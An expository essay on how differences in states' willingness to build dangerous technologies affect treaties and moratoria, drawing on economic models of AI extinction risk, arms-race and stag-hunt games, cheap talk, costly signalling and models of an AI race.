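# Whether differences in willingness to develop dangerous technologies undermine agreements to forgo them

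## What differs between actors, and how an agreement can fail

An agreement to forgo a technology is a treaty, moratorium or informal pact whose parties promise not to develop the technology, or not to possess it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is one such treaty, and the pause that biologists observed on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 was an informal agreement. The parties usually differ in how much they want the technology. Economists, game theorists and scholars of international relations have asked whether these differences prevent an agreement from forming or cause it to fail later.

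Suppose that five states could each build a technology that might bring great wealth or military power but might also kill a very large number of people. Four of them would rather that nobody built it. The fifth is unsure, or keen to build it. Whether the four can still make an agreement, bring the fifth into it, and trust everyone to keep it depends in large part on why the fifth state is keen and how much the other four know about it.

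### Where willingness comes from

An actor's willingness is its readiness to develop the technology. Two governments may be equally willing, one because it expects large gains and the other because it expects modest gains but thinks the danger is remote. Governments also differ in how averse they are to risk, how wrong they think it is to expose others to danger without their consent, and how much they fear that a rival will develop the technology first.

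A small change in one of these factors can reverse a decision. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for AI that speeds up economic growth. His model assumes a planner who maximises everyone's expected welfare, and AI that raises growth to 10% a year, compared with the roughly 2% that the United States has averaged for a century and a half. The model is useful for seeing how much the answer changes when one input changes, but not for judging how dangerous AI is, because Jones made up the probabilities for illustration.

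An earlier version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, contains the simplest form of the rule. The planner should keep using the AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly probability that the AI kills everyone, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American v is about 6: a year of life is worth some $250,000, and a year's consumption is about $40,000. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the cost is 6% and the gain 10%, so the planner starts. As people grow richer, v rises, and the planner stops when it reaches 10.

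How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. At a coefficient of 1, called logarithmic utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next dollar, and welfare can rise without limit. The same doubling cuts that value to a quarter at a coefficient of 2 and to an eighth at 3, and in both cases welfare has a ceiling. People near the ceiling would gain little from more wealth compared with what they would lose by dying.

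The logarithmic planner runs the AI for 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With a coefficient of 2 the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. In a second model Jones turns the choice into a single gamble, taken once, and finds the highest risk of extinction at which the planner would still go ahead:

| Coefficient | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10%, death rates halved | Infinite consumption at once, death rates unchanged |
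|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), a later talk that summarizes the published article, gives first-column values of 33% for logarithmic utility and 2% or less for coefficients of 2 or 3. The working paper's 4.9% is a little higher, but in both sets of figures the cautious planner accepts only a small fraction of the risk that the logarithmic planner accepts.

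The last column reflects how little even infinite wealth can add to welfare when the coefficient is 2. Jones's numbers put the welfare of an average American today at 6 and the ceiling at 7, so the gain is at most a sixth. If the alternative were no growth, the highest risk of losing everything that would be worth taking is one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would raise welfare towards the ceiling anyway, which halves the figure to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with a wider set of scenarios. Their planner, given a realistic aversion to risk, may refuse AI that can replace all human labour if no amount of safety work brings the risk of extinction to zero. That result is overturned only if welfare has no ceiling.

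Longer lives also affect how much risk is worth accepting, as the middle column shows. Extra years of life are not subject to the limit on how much extra consumption can benefit people. They can also be compared directly with the danger, because a person loses as much by dying of cancer as by dying of AI. A government that expects the technology to cure disease may therefore rationally accept a risk several times greater than an equally cautious government that expects only cheaper goods.

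Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss in the simple rule doubles to 12%, and even the logarithmic planner never starts. Wealth matters too. Jones remarks in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that poorer countries might tolerate more of the risk than rich ones, because an extra thousand dollars means more to them. In the formula, with a coefficient of 2, a population that consumes half as much as Americans values a year of life at two and a half years of consumption, not six. Its planner would go ahead at the 2% risk that stops the American planner.

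Governments that agree on the facts can still choose differently if they hold different moral views about whose lives count. The size of the population cancels out of Jones's rule because everyone who bears the risk also shares in the growth. It no longer cancels when one state builds the technology, keeps the gains and exposes its neighbours to the danger. Suppose there are five states of equal size and wealth, and building the technology brings growth of 10% to the builder and a yearly risk of 1% to all five. A government that counts only its own citizens weighs a loss of 6% from the risk against a gain of 10%, and builds. A government that gives foreign lives equal weight counts the loss as 30%, and holds back.

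Another moral choice is whether to count people not yet born. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an essay on when to launch AI far more capable than humans, deliberately counts only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and the essay assumes that medicine developed by such AI could give them 1,400. The launch is then worthwhile at any risk of annihilation below 97%, judged by expected years of life alone. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would fall to a third. In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay as they are. If the AI halves death rates, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Jones's planner also treats a one-in-ten chance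 of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think it is much worse, and for them all these limits are too high.

Fear of rivals differs from the other sources because it depends on what someone else will do. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguishes how much a government will give up for a little more security from how hostile it thinks the other side is. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did, and in the first years of peace it was also more willing to give up other things for security. France kept the larger army. A state that sees a rival as very hostile and will give up a lot for security may build a weapon it would much prefer did not exist.

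### Two games

Game theorists use two small games to separate the state that wants an advantage from the state that is only afraid of being left behind. In both tables the first number is state A's payoff, the second is state B's, and higher is better. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B forgoes | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A forgoes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A develops** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by developing, and the same is true for B. So both develop and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if neither had developed. In a single play, each is an unconditional developer, an actor that develops regardless of what the others do. Signing a promise not to develop makes no difference, since each side still does best by breaking it.

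The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off after a rabbit, and then the rest go hungry.

| | B forgoes | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A forgoes** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A develops** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B forgoes the technology, A now does best to forgo it too. An agreement between these two states is self-enforcing, meaning that it is in each state's own interest to keep it, and no outside authority is needed to compel them. But if A expects B to develop the technology, A does better to develop it as well. Each state is a conditional restrainer, which holds back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

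If the payoffs are read as amounts, we can calculate how confident A must be that B will hold back. Let p be the probability A assigns to this. Forgoing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A, and developing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A forgoes when p is above one half. The threshold rises as the payoff for being the only one to forgo falls. If that payoff is −3 instead of 1, p must be above five sixths. Jervis thought the fear of being the only one to hold back was the strongest force behind arms competition between states that would all be content with peace. In the case of the five states, suppose that a single developer would leave the rest exposed, and that each of the four reluctant states is sure the other three will hold back. Each then needs the fifth to be at least 50% likely to hold back, or 83% with the lower payoff. If the fifth state is unsure, its probability of holding back might fall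 between these two thresholds.

The two actors can also have preferences from different games. Suppose A has the preferences of the stag hunt, B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, and each knows the other's. B will develop the technology whatever A does. A expects this and develops it too, even though A would have held back if it had expected B to do the same.

Repetition makes cooperation easier to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma. If the states meet repeatedly with no known end, each can answer a breach by developing in later rounds, and the loss of future cooperation can outweigh the gain from cheating. Jervis notes that the game then resembles the stag hunt. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, adds that such reciprocity requires states to be able to tell cooperation from defection. There may also be no later rounds if a technology gives its first owner a decisive lead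 or destroys everyone on first use. Repetition does little to restrain a state that would rather see everybody develop than nobody, because the punishment for cheating is an outcome it prefers to mutual restraint.

### Three kinds of failure

An agreement may never be made, the most willing actors may stay outside it, or a party may break it or leave. Climate treaties provide examples of each. In 1992 the European Community offered to tax carbon if the other industrial democracies did the same. They refused, so no agreement was made and the Community dropped the tax (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The Community behaved as a conditional restrainer would.

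Five years later governments did agree on the Kyoto Protocol, which capped the emissions of industrial countries for 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target, and in December 2011 it withdrew. *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?* (Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre, 2013) treats withdrawal as a separate problem from non-compliance. This distinction matters because a party that leaves under the treaty's own procedure breaks no rule, so penalties for cheating do not apply to it.

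Negotiators can usually fix one failure by accepting another. After the United States pulled out of Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb before they would ratify. Russia joined with an allowance larger than its emissions, and China and India joined on terms that required no cuts. Barrett concludes that a treaty has to get states to join and comply while still requiring something substantial of them. Nearly every state joined the 1992 framework convention on climate change, and compliance was perfect, but the convention didn't oblige any state to reduce emissions. A ban on a dangerous technology would fail in the same way if every state signed it because it covered only what none of them wanted to build.

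Barrett (1998) argued that international cooperation is limited more by the difficulty of deterring free riders than by the difficulty of enforcing compliance. Climate treaties are only a partial comparison, because a state outside one adds just its own share to the common harm, while a single state outside an agreement on some dangerous technologies could cause the whole disaster.

### Known and hidden differences

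If everyone knows that the fifth state is keen to build the technology, and why, the other four can at least bargain with it. They can offer a side payment, which may be money, another technology or some other benefit, in return for restraint. Russia's surplus allowance under Kyoto worked rather like one. Or they can decide that no offer they are willing to make would be enough, and prepare for the fifth state to build. What might work depends on why the state is keen. New evidence can narrow a disagreement about the danger, but it won't sway a government that accepts the danger and wants the benefit anyway. Money may not sway a government that is mainly afraid of its neighbours.

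Hidden differences are harder to deal with. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to play down what it would gain by exploiting the others and to stress what it gains from mutual restraint. A state that intends to cheat has good reason to say the same things, so such statements reveal little about its intentions. A state hoping for a side payment has the opposite incentive, to seem keener to develop the technology than it is. Inspection helps with hidden conduct, but Jervis points out that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what the other side will want in future, because leaders and values change. When nobody can identify the states that would develop the technology whatever others did, suspicion of a few may spread through a whole population of states.

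Willingness can also differ within a state. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if that happened. Canada changed course on Kyoto partly because its government changed, though the government that ratified the protocol had not adopted the policies needed to comply. A state's willingness can therefore shift with an election or the outcome of a dispute among advisers, and its treaty partners may learn of the shift late.

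Some technologies can be developed without a state. In 2015 Sam Altman, then head of a firm that invests in startups, told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, then announced that he had funded OpenAI, a new venture in AI safety research. Jones suspects that entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. If a single firm or laboratory can go ahead without anyone's permission, the average person's caution offers little protection.

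## Models of fear: how a few willing states can lead all to arm

In the five-state example, everyone knew which state might be keen to develop the technology. Suppose instead that any of the five might be, and that each government knows only its own preference. A government that would rather forgo the technology may then develop it to guard against a rival, which may itself be developing it only as a precaution.

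The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of chain in 1960. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Jervis attributed such spirals partly to governments' failure to understand them. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that fully rational governments can also fall into them, and worked out when they do.

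### The arms race game

Two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each one's payoff depends on its own choice and its rival's:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −c | μ − c |
| **Hold back** | −d | 0 |

Here d is the loss from being the only one without the weapon, μ is the gain from being the only one with it, and c is the cost of building. Both states know d and μ, but each knows only its own c. A state with a lower c is more willing to build. The cost covers more than money, so c is lower for a leader who enjoys the prestige of a nuclear power, or wants to please voters who do, and higher for one who would rather spend the money on fighting poverty.

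Each state knows only the distribution of its rival's cost, F(c), which is the share of possible rivals whose cost is c or less. The two states' costs are independent. All costs are below d, so any state would build if it were sure that its rival was building.

A state whose cost is below μ builds whatever it expects, which makes it an unconditional developer. All the others are conditional restrainers with the preferences of the stag hunt. Let p be the chance that the rival builds. Building is then worth (1 − p)μ − c and holding back is worth −pd, so a state builds if

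c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd

States with costs below the right-hand side build, and the rest hold back. Since d is larger than μ, this cut-off rises with p.

The unconditional developers build in any case. Their presence makes p greater than zero, so a state whose cost is just above μ builds too. That raises p again and tips a slightly more reluctant state, and so on. The multiplier condition determines whether the process runs through the whole population:

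F(c)d ≥ c for every c

Suppose a state whose cost of building is c expects all states with lower costs to build. It faces one of them with probability F(c), so its expected loss from staying unarmed is F(c)d. If F(c)d is at least c for every value of c, arming spreads to every state.

Baliga and Sjöström's first theorem shows that if the multiplier condition holds and μ is above zero, however slightly, the game has only one equilibrium (a set of choices in which each side does the best it can given what the other does). In that equilibrium every state builds, although every state would have preferred that neither did. The theorem also shows that if the condition fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some states hold back.

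### A worked example

Suppose building is worth d = 10 to a state whose rival builds and μ = 0.4 to a state whose rival does not, and that states' costs of building are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Then 5% of states have costs below 0.4 and are unconditional developers, which build whatever they expect their rival to do. A state that sees a 5% chance of facing one builds if its cost is at most 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88, as it is for 11% of states. When the chance of facing a state that builds is 11%, the cut-off rises to 1.46, and 18% of states build. After eight steps, all states build.

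If most states instead have high costs, with F(c) = (c/8)² and μ = 1.79, unconditional developers again make up 5% of states, but development stops spreading at about 12%.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs spread evenly: share that builds (%) | 5 | 11 | 18 | 27 | 37 | 50 | 65 | 82 | 100 |
| Costs mostly high: share that builds (%) | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

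The number of nearly willing states accounts for the difference. Where costs are spread evenly, another 6% of states are so close to building that a 5% risk would make them build. Where costs are mostly high, fewer than 3% are that close, even though building alone brings more than four times the gain. The number of unconditional developers is therefore a poor guide to whether an agreement is safe. If μ falls to 0.04 in the evenly spread population, only one state in 200 is an unconditional developer, and every state still builds, though the chain takes 17 steps instead of eight.

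The population with mostly high costs is safer, but universal building is still an equilibrium there. If a scare led states to put the chance of facing an armed rival above about 39%, fear would again feed on itself until every state built.

The spread of willingness among states matters as well as its average. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the multiplier condition fails when costs cluster tightly around one value. Suppose that 5% of states are unconditional developers and all the rest have costs close to 4, which is also the average in the evenly spread population. None of the rest would build in response to a 5% risk, because only states with costs below 0.88 would do so. They would build only if they put the risk at 37.5% or more. So when two populations have similar average costs and the same share of unconditional developers, every state in the more varied population can end up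 arming, while only the unconditional developers arm in the other.

The earlier *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) models only two types of state, greedy and security-seeking. Without types in between, no chain of fear can form, and if greedy states are rare enough, security-seeking states have no reason to arm. Some gradation between the two types seems likely, because willingness has so many sources. It is much less clear that real governments differ as widely, or as evenly, as the multiplier condition requires.

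### Talk without enforcement

In this game, a treaty that no outside authority can enforce is what economists call cheap talk, their term for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. Such talk may not help, because even a state that plans to build has reason to sound peaceful. For this reason, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that an agreement to cooperate in a stag hunt conveys nothing about what the players will do.

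Suppose each state announces "hawk" or "dove" before deciding whether to build. In the simplest arrangement, tough states say "hawk" and reluctant states say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone still builds under this arrangement when the multiplier condition holds. Saying "hawk" would alert the rival, so the toughest states would rather say "dove".

They found a less obvious arrangement that does work:

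- Very tough states, including all the unconditional developers, say "dove" and then build if the rival says "dove" too.
- Fairly tough states, whose costs are a little higher, say "hawk".
- Normal states, the most reluctant, say "dove" and hold back if they hear "dove" in return.

If both say "hawk", neither builds, because only fairly tough states say "hawk" and each is content not to build if the other doesn't. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build.

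When Baliga and Sjöström's equations are applied to the evenly spread population above, 19% of states are very tough, 17% are fairly tough and 64% are normal. A very tough state says "dove" because it wants an unarmed rival, and its rival has a 64% chance of holding back after "dove" (if it is normal) but only a 17% chance after "hawk" (if it is fairly tough). Normal states also say "dove", because "hawk" would draw them into an arms race with every state except the fairly tough. A fairly tough state mainly wants to match what its rival does, and by saying "hawk" it learns for certain what that will be. If it said "dove" and heard "dove" back, there would be a 23% chance that the rival was about to build.

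Talk works here because the fairly tough states, which would have been the next to arm out of fear, identify themselves by saying "hawk". That leaves only very tough and normal states saying "dove", and the normal states are so much less inclined to arm that fear of the very tough ones alone does not lead them to do so.

The second theorem covers populations in which everyone would build if there were no talk. It states that talk can bring the chance of an arms race as close to zero as one likes, provided μ is small enough and unconditional developers are therefore rare enough. The example gives an idea of how rare that is (figures rounded):

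| Outcome with talk | 5% unconditional developers | 0.5% unconditional developers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 44% | 73% |
| Only one builds | 24% | 19% |
| Both build | 32% | 9% |

If the states could not talk, both would build every time in either column. Talk helps a great deal, but even when only one state in 200 is an unconditional developer, almost a fifth of pairs end with one side arming alone. Baliga and Sjöström show that some of this is unavoidable. In any equilibrium where talk prevents an otherwise certain arms race, unconditional developers must sometimes be able to arm against peaceful rivals, because no such state will reveal itself. The Soviet Union's secret violation of the biological weapons ban was a betrayal of this kind.

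The theorem shows only that talk can work. There is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages, and there is one in which talk secures restraint only about half the time. For talk to work, the two governments would have to share the understanding that if both sound threatening, neither will build, which is an odd understanding to share. Talk is also useless if the gain from moving first is large, because the game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

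### The naval talks of 1912 and 1935

Baliga and Sjöström give two British attempts to limit the German navy as examples. In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. Baliga and Sjöström class Britain as a sincere dove, which meant to build warships only if Germany did not sound peaceful. Germany responded as a hawk, and both countries built warships.

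In 1935 Britain behaved in much the same way, but this time Germany seemed accommodating and signed an accord limiting its fleet to 35% of Britain's. The British knew they could not easily judge Hitler's strength, and decided that trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler did not intend to respect the treaties he signed, so in the model's terms he was a very tough type who said "dove".

These cases illustrate the categories but don't test the model, because the authors assigned each government its type after seeing what it did. The 1912 case also fits rather loosely. Britain had already been through a naval scare in 1909, so the German response prolonged a race that was already under way. And if Germany really was fairly tough in the model's sense, a hawkish British message would have led both sides to hold back, which is hard to believe. The 1935 accord fits better. It shows how a state can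 reasonably sign an agreement, given what it knows, and still be exploited by a partner it couldn't tell from a sincere one.

### Talk in the laboratory

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the game on 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each played once, for money, with an anonymous partner. Participants had a 10% chance of a building cost of 3, a 40% chance of 5.1 and a 50% chance of a high cost, with d set to 11 and μ to 5. In some sessions the high cost was 9, so in theory building should stop spreading once half the participants build. In others it was 8, so everyone should build.

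This change made no significant difference to how many people built. Talk did reduce building, even in the sessions where theory predicted that everyone would build without it. The failure to find a multiplier effect is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because in theory participants with a cost of 8 had very little reason to behave differently from those with a cost of 9. If half of all partners build, a participant with a cost of 8 expects to lose 5.5 points whether or not they build. Still, the model requires people to follow a long chain of reasoning and to trust that their rivals have too, and Khan's result gives no sign that they do. Participants wrote messages in their own words, so the result on talk does not show that talk worked through the pattern of hawks and doves that Baliga and Sjöström describe.

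Other experiments suggest that Aumann was too pessimistic about talk, though not entirely wrong. Charness (1998) tested his conjecture directly and, as Khan recounts, found that pairs coordinated on the better outcome when the sender chose a message before an action, but behaved differently when the order was reversed. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with letting players see their partner's previous move. Messages worked better in games that gave players a reason to be truthful, while seeing the previous move worked better in the others.

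Talk may also help less when cooperation is very risky, as it is for a state that could end up the only one to forgo a decisive weapon. In McDaniel's (2011) *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, only one player knew whether the game was a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. According to Khan, talk benefited that player only when the stag hunt carried little risk.

### When the fear does not spread

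The spiral requires distrust on both sides. Suppose that, in the evenly spread example, one state's cost becomes public and is above 0.88, as it would be for 89% of states. There is then an equilibrium in which both states hold back, unless the rival is an unconditional developer. The open state knows that the risk of facing such a rival is only 5%, and the rival knows that the open state has no wish to build. So a single government may be able to stop the spiral by convincing others of its preferences. But it would have to show how it would choose, which is harder than showing that a missile silo is empty.

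States that would never build also limit the spiral. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, extended their model to include unconditional doves, who stay peaceful even when certain of facing an aggressor. Doves make nearly peaceful states feel safer, which reassures those a little less peaceful. Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 12.5, with d at 10 and μ at 0.625. Then 5% of states are unconditional developers, as before, but 20% are unconditional doves, and only 20% of all states end up building.

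The 2009 paper also drops the assumption that the two states' costs are independent. If both want weapons because of an oil field between them, each can take its own eagerness as a sign of the other's. This makes states that are almost willing to arm more fearful. If the two states' costs are very closely correlated, however, each knows its rival's preferences fairly well, and a peaceful equilibrium may become possible again.

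In a game of chicken, where a clash is worse than giving way, a rival's aggression makes a state less inclined to arm or fight. A few states that are aggressive whatever their rivals do then lead timid states to back down, which encourages bolder states to be aggressive, which leads more states to back down. If both sides know that one is slightly more hostile, that side becomes very aggressive and the other gives in. An agreement to forgo a technology would be at risk here too, but from the keen state's confidence rather than the reluctant state's fear.

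*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses a model of two states bargaining over territory to examine when fear causes aggression. Fear drives aggression if the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression comes from a lack of fear, because each side expects the other to back down. The result assumes that a state can always avoid conflict by giving way, so it applies less well to a weapon that could be used in a surprise attack.

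### Repetition

Repetition encourages restraint in this game, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) analyzes an infinitely repeated version and finds that, if states care enough about the future, the fear of setting off an arms race restrains even some states that would have armed in a single play whatever they expected other states to do.

Repeating the game can greatly reduce building. In the population discussed here, 20% of states are unconditional doves and 20% build when the game is played once. If the game is repeated and each state values the next round's payoffs at 90% of the current round's, only 1.5% of states build at the outset, by Balsgaard's formula.

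Unconditional doves do harm in the repeated game because they never retaliate. If d falls to 8.75, so that doves make up 30% of states, the share that builds in a single play drops from 20% to 14%. But in the repeated game, the share that builds at the outset rises from 1.5% to 2%, because an aggressive state is less likely to face retaliation. Balsgaard concludes that a government should make its promise to forgo nuclear weapons conditional on what others do.

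Balsgaard also offers the model as an explanation of why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but in 2015 there were nine. The fear of provoking a rival may well have contributed, but so may the Non-Proliferation Treaty, domestic politics and the psychology of individual leaders, and we cannot tell from the low count alone how much each mattered.

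### Signals that cost something

A state that wants to be trusted can take a step that an aggressor would find too risky to copy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that such steps, called costly signals, can build trust if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Kydd applies the idea to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

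In this model two states meet twice, usually with less at stake the first time. Benign states have stag hunt preferences, and hostile states have prisoner's dilemma preferences. Both kinds lose the same amount when exploited, but only hostile states gain by exploiting others, so a benign state is always somewhat more willing to cooperate. If the early stakes are too low, a hostile state will also cooperate so that it can cheat later, when more is at stake. If the early stakes are too high, even a benign state will not risk cooperating.

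The payoffs in an experiment from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) show how wide the useful range is. In the second round, two benign players got $1 each if both cooperated and 33 cents each if both defected. A player who cooperated alone got nothing, and a benign player who exploited a partner got 67 cents. Hostile players got $1 for exploiting a partner and 67 cents for mutual cooperation. If there is a one-in-three chance that the partner is benign, cooperation is a reliable signal when the first-round stakes are between two-thirds of the second-round stakes and twice as large. If the chance is one in ten, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25% of the second-round stakes. Some range always exists, as Kydd claimed, but it is very narrow for distrustful governments, and there may be no concession of the right size if the technology gives its first owner its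 full advantage at once.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play this game repeatedly with changing partners. The effects were in the direction the theory predicted. Benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round when the early stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. Benign pairs did best when the early stakes were in the middle.

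Benign pairs cooperated much less than predicted, though. In 14 of the 18 conditions, the theory predicted that they would always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of initial trust, their cooperation peaked at just over 40%. Even when each player had a two-in-three chance of being benign, it reached at most 54%. With low initial trust and intermediate stakes, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate. Many of the players who defected were too pessimistic. In conditions where benign players should have cooperated at the start, those who did so later guessed their partner's type correctly 79% of the time, against 65% for those who defected. Their caution also lowered their expected earnings. With high trust and first-round stakes at 60% of the second-round stakes, benign players could expect 91 cents from cooperating at the start and 65 cents from defecting.

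## Models of races in which states weigh catastrophe differently

In the arms race game, a state fears only that its rival will build the weapon. With some technologies, a state also has reason to fear building them itself, because an accident or a loss of control would harm it as much as anyone else. This risk makes restraint more attractive, but two governments may fear it to very different degrees. Recent models of these races mostly concern artificial superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human performance at nearly every task. In most of them, both states have the same view of the danger, so working out what happens when their views differ takes some further calculation.

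### The moratorium model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states simultaneously make a single choice to race or pause. Racing is faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, whereas a state that pauses and wins faces no such risk.

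A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser then gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 0 the loser shares fully in the benefits, and at W = 1 it gets nothing. In a catastrophe each state gets −C, so C = 3 means catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The odds of winning depend on the capability gap between the states and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is large, neither a lead nor extra speed makes much difference to who wins.

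Suppose the states are equally capable, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. With C = 3, each state faces these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Race** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Racing alone is worth 0.33, which is 82% of 0.40, the value of a risky win (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3). The game is a stag hunt because each state does best by pausing if the other pauses and by racing if the other races.

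Whether this holds depends on C. Let L be the chance that a state loses when both make the same choice. A state answers a pause with a pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

For the two equal states above, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The second is much higher because a state that pauses alone cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, since its racing rival usually wins.

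Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to distinguish four situations. In Preemption, C is below both states' lower thresholds, and both race. In Trust, C is between the thresholds, and both would pause if each were confident that the other would. In Safe Harmony, C is above the upper thresholds, and each pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it needs the speed to catch up.

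The authors argue that a moratorium may be closer than most people think, because researchers, governments and the public have grown more worried since 2023 about losing control of AI. But the increase in worry does not show where any government stands on the scale of C. The 15% is also a rough choice, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

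A more serious problem is that a pause in the model is only a temporary halt for safety. Two pausing states get 0.5 each because one of them still goes on to win safely. An agreement to forgo the technology for decades would be worth less to them. If each state valued it at 0.25, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 3.6, and the two states with C = 3 would both race.

### Two states with different valuations

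Roussel and colleagues assume that both states share one value of C, and leave differing beliefs to future work. But their thresholds apply to each state separately, so we can give each state its own C. The next table shows the results of this extension, which they did not carry out. The states are equally capable, W is 1, σ is 0.1, and each state knows how the other values catastrophe.

| C for state A | C for state B | Average | Result | Chance of catastrophe |
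|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | 0 or 15% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | 0 or 15% |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Both race | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 | A races, B pauses | 12% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | 0 or 15% |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | Both pause | 0 |

The two states can both pause only if the less worried one's valuation of catastrophe is above 1.6. When A is at 1 and B is at 5, B would pause if A did, but A races whatever B does. B is not worried enough to pause alone, so it races too. If B is at 10 instead, it pauses alone, giving up most of its chance of winning to cut the risk of catastrophe by three points.

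A wide gap in how states weigh catastrophe does not in itself make a pause less secure. A pause between states at 2 and 10 is more secure than one between two states at 6, because in the first pair B will pause whatever A does, and A prefers to pause once it knows that.

The difference between states' valuations does affect how much trust a pause requires. Two states at 3 will both pause if each puts the chance that the other will do so above 48%. With states at 2 and 4, the more worried one needs only 31% confidence that the other will pause, but the less worried one needs 79%. If valuations were hidden, every state below 1.6 would develop the technology whatever it expected its rival to do, and fear of such states could spread as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's game. A state at 2 would race if it put the chance of facing such a state above 21%, even if it expected every other kind of rival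 to pause.

States may also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose racing still raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but each state has its own estimate r of the risk. If the other state pauses, a state will also pause when r × (1 + C) is at least 0.39. A state with a C of 3 must put the risk at about 10% or more to pause. If it puts the risk at only 5%, it races unless its C is at least 6.8. Two governments that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore still end up in a race.

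Which state is less worried also matters. If one state has a modest lead (a capability gap of 0.1, so that it wins 73% of the time when both make the same choice), its thresholds fall to 0.4 and 4.3, while the laggard's rise to 2.8 and 13.4. If the leader weighs catastrophe at 2 and the laggard at 4, they can sustain a pause. If those valuations are swapped, both race, because the laggard cares too little about catastrophe to give up its best chance of catching up.

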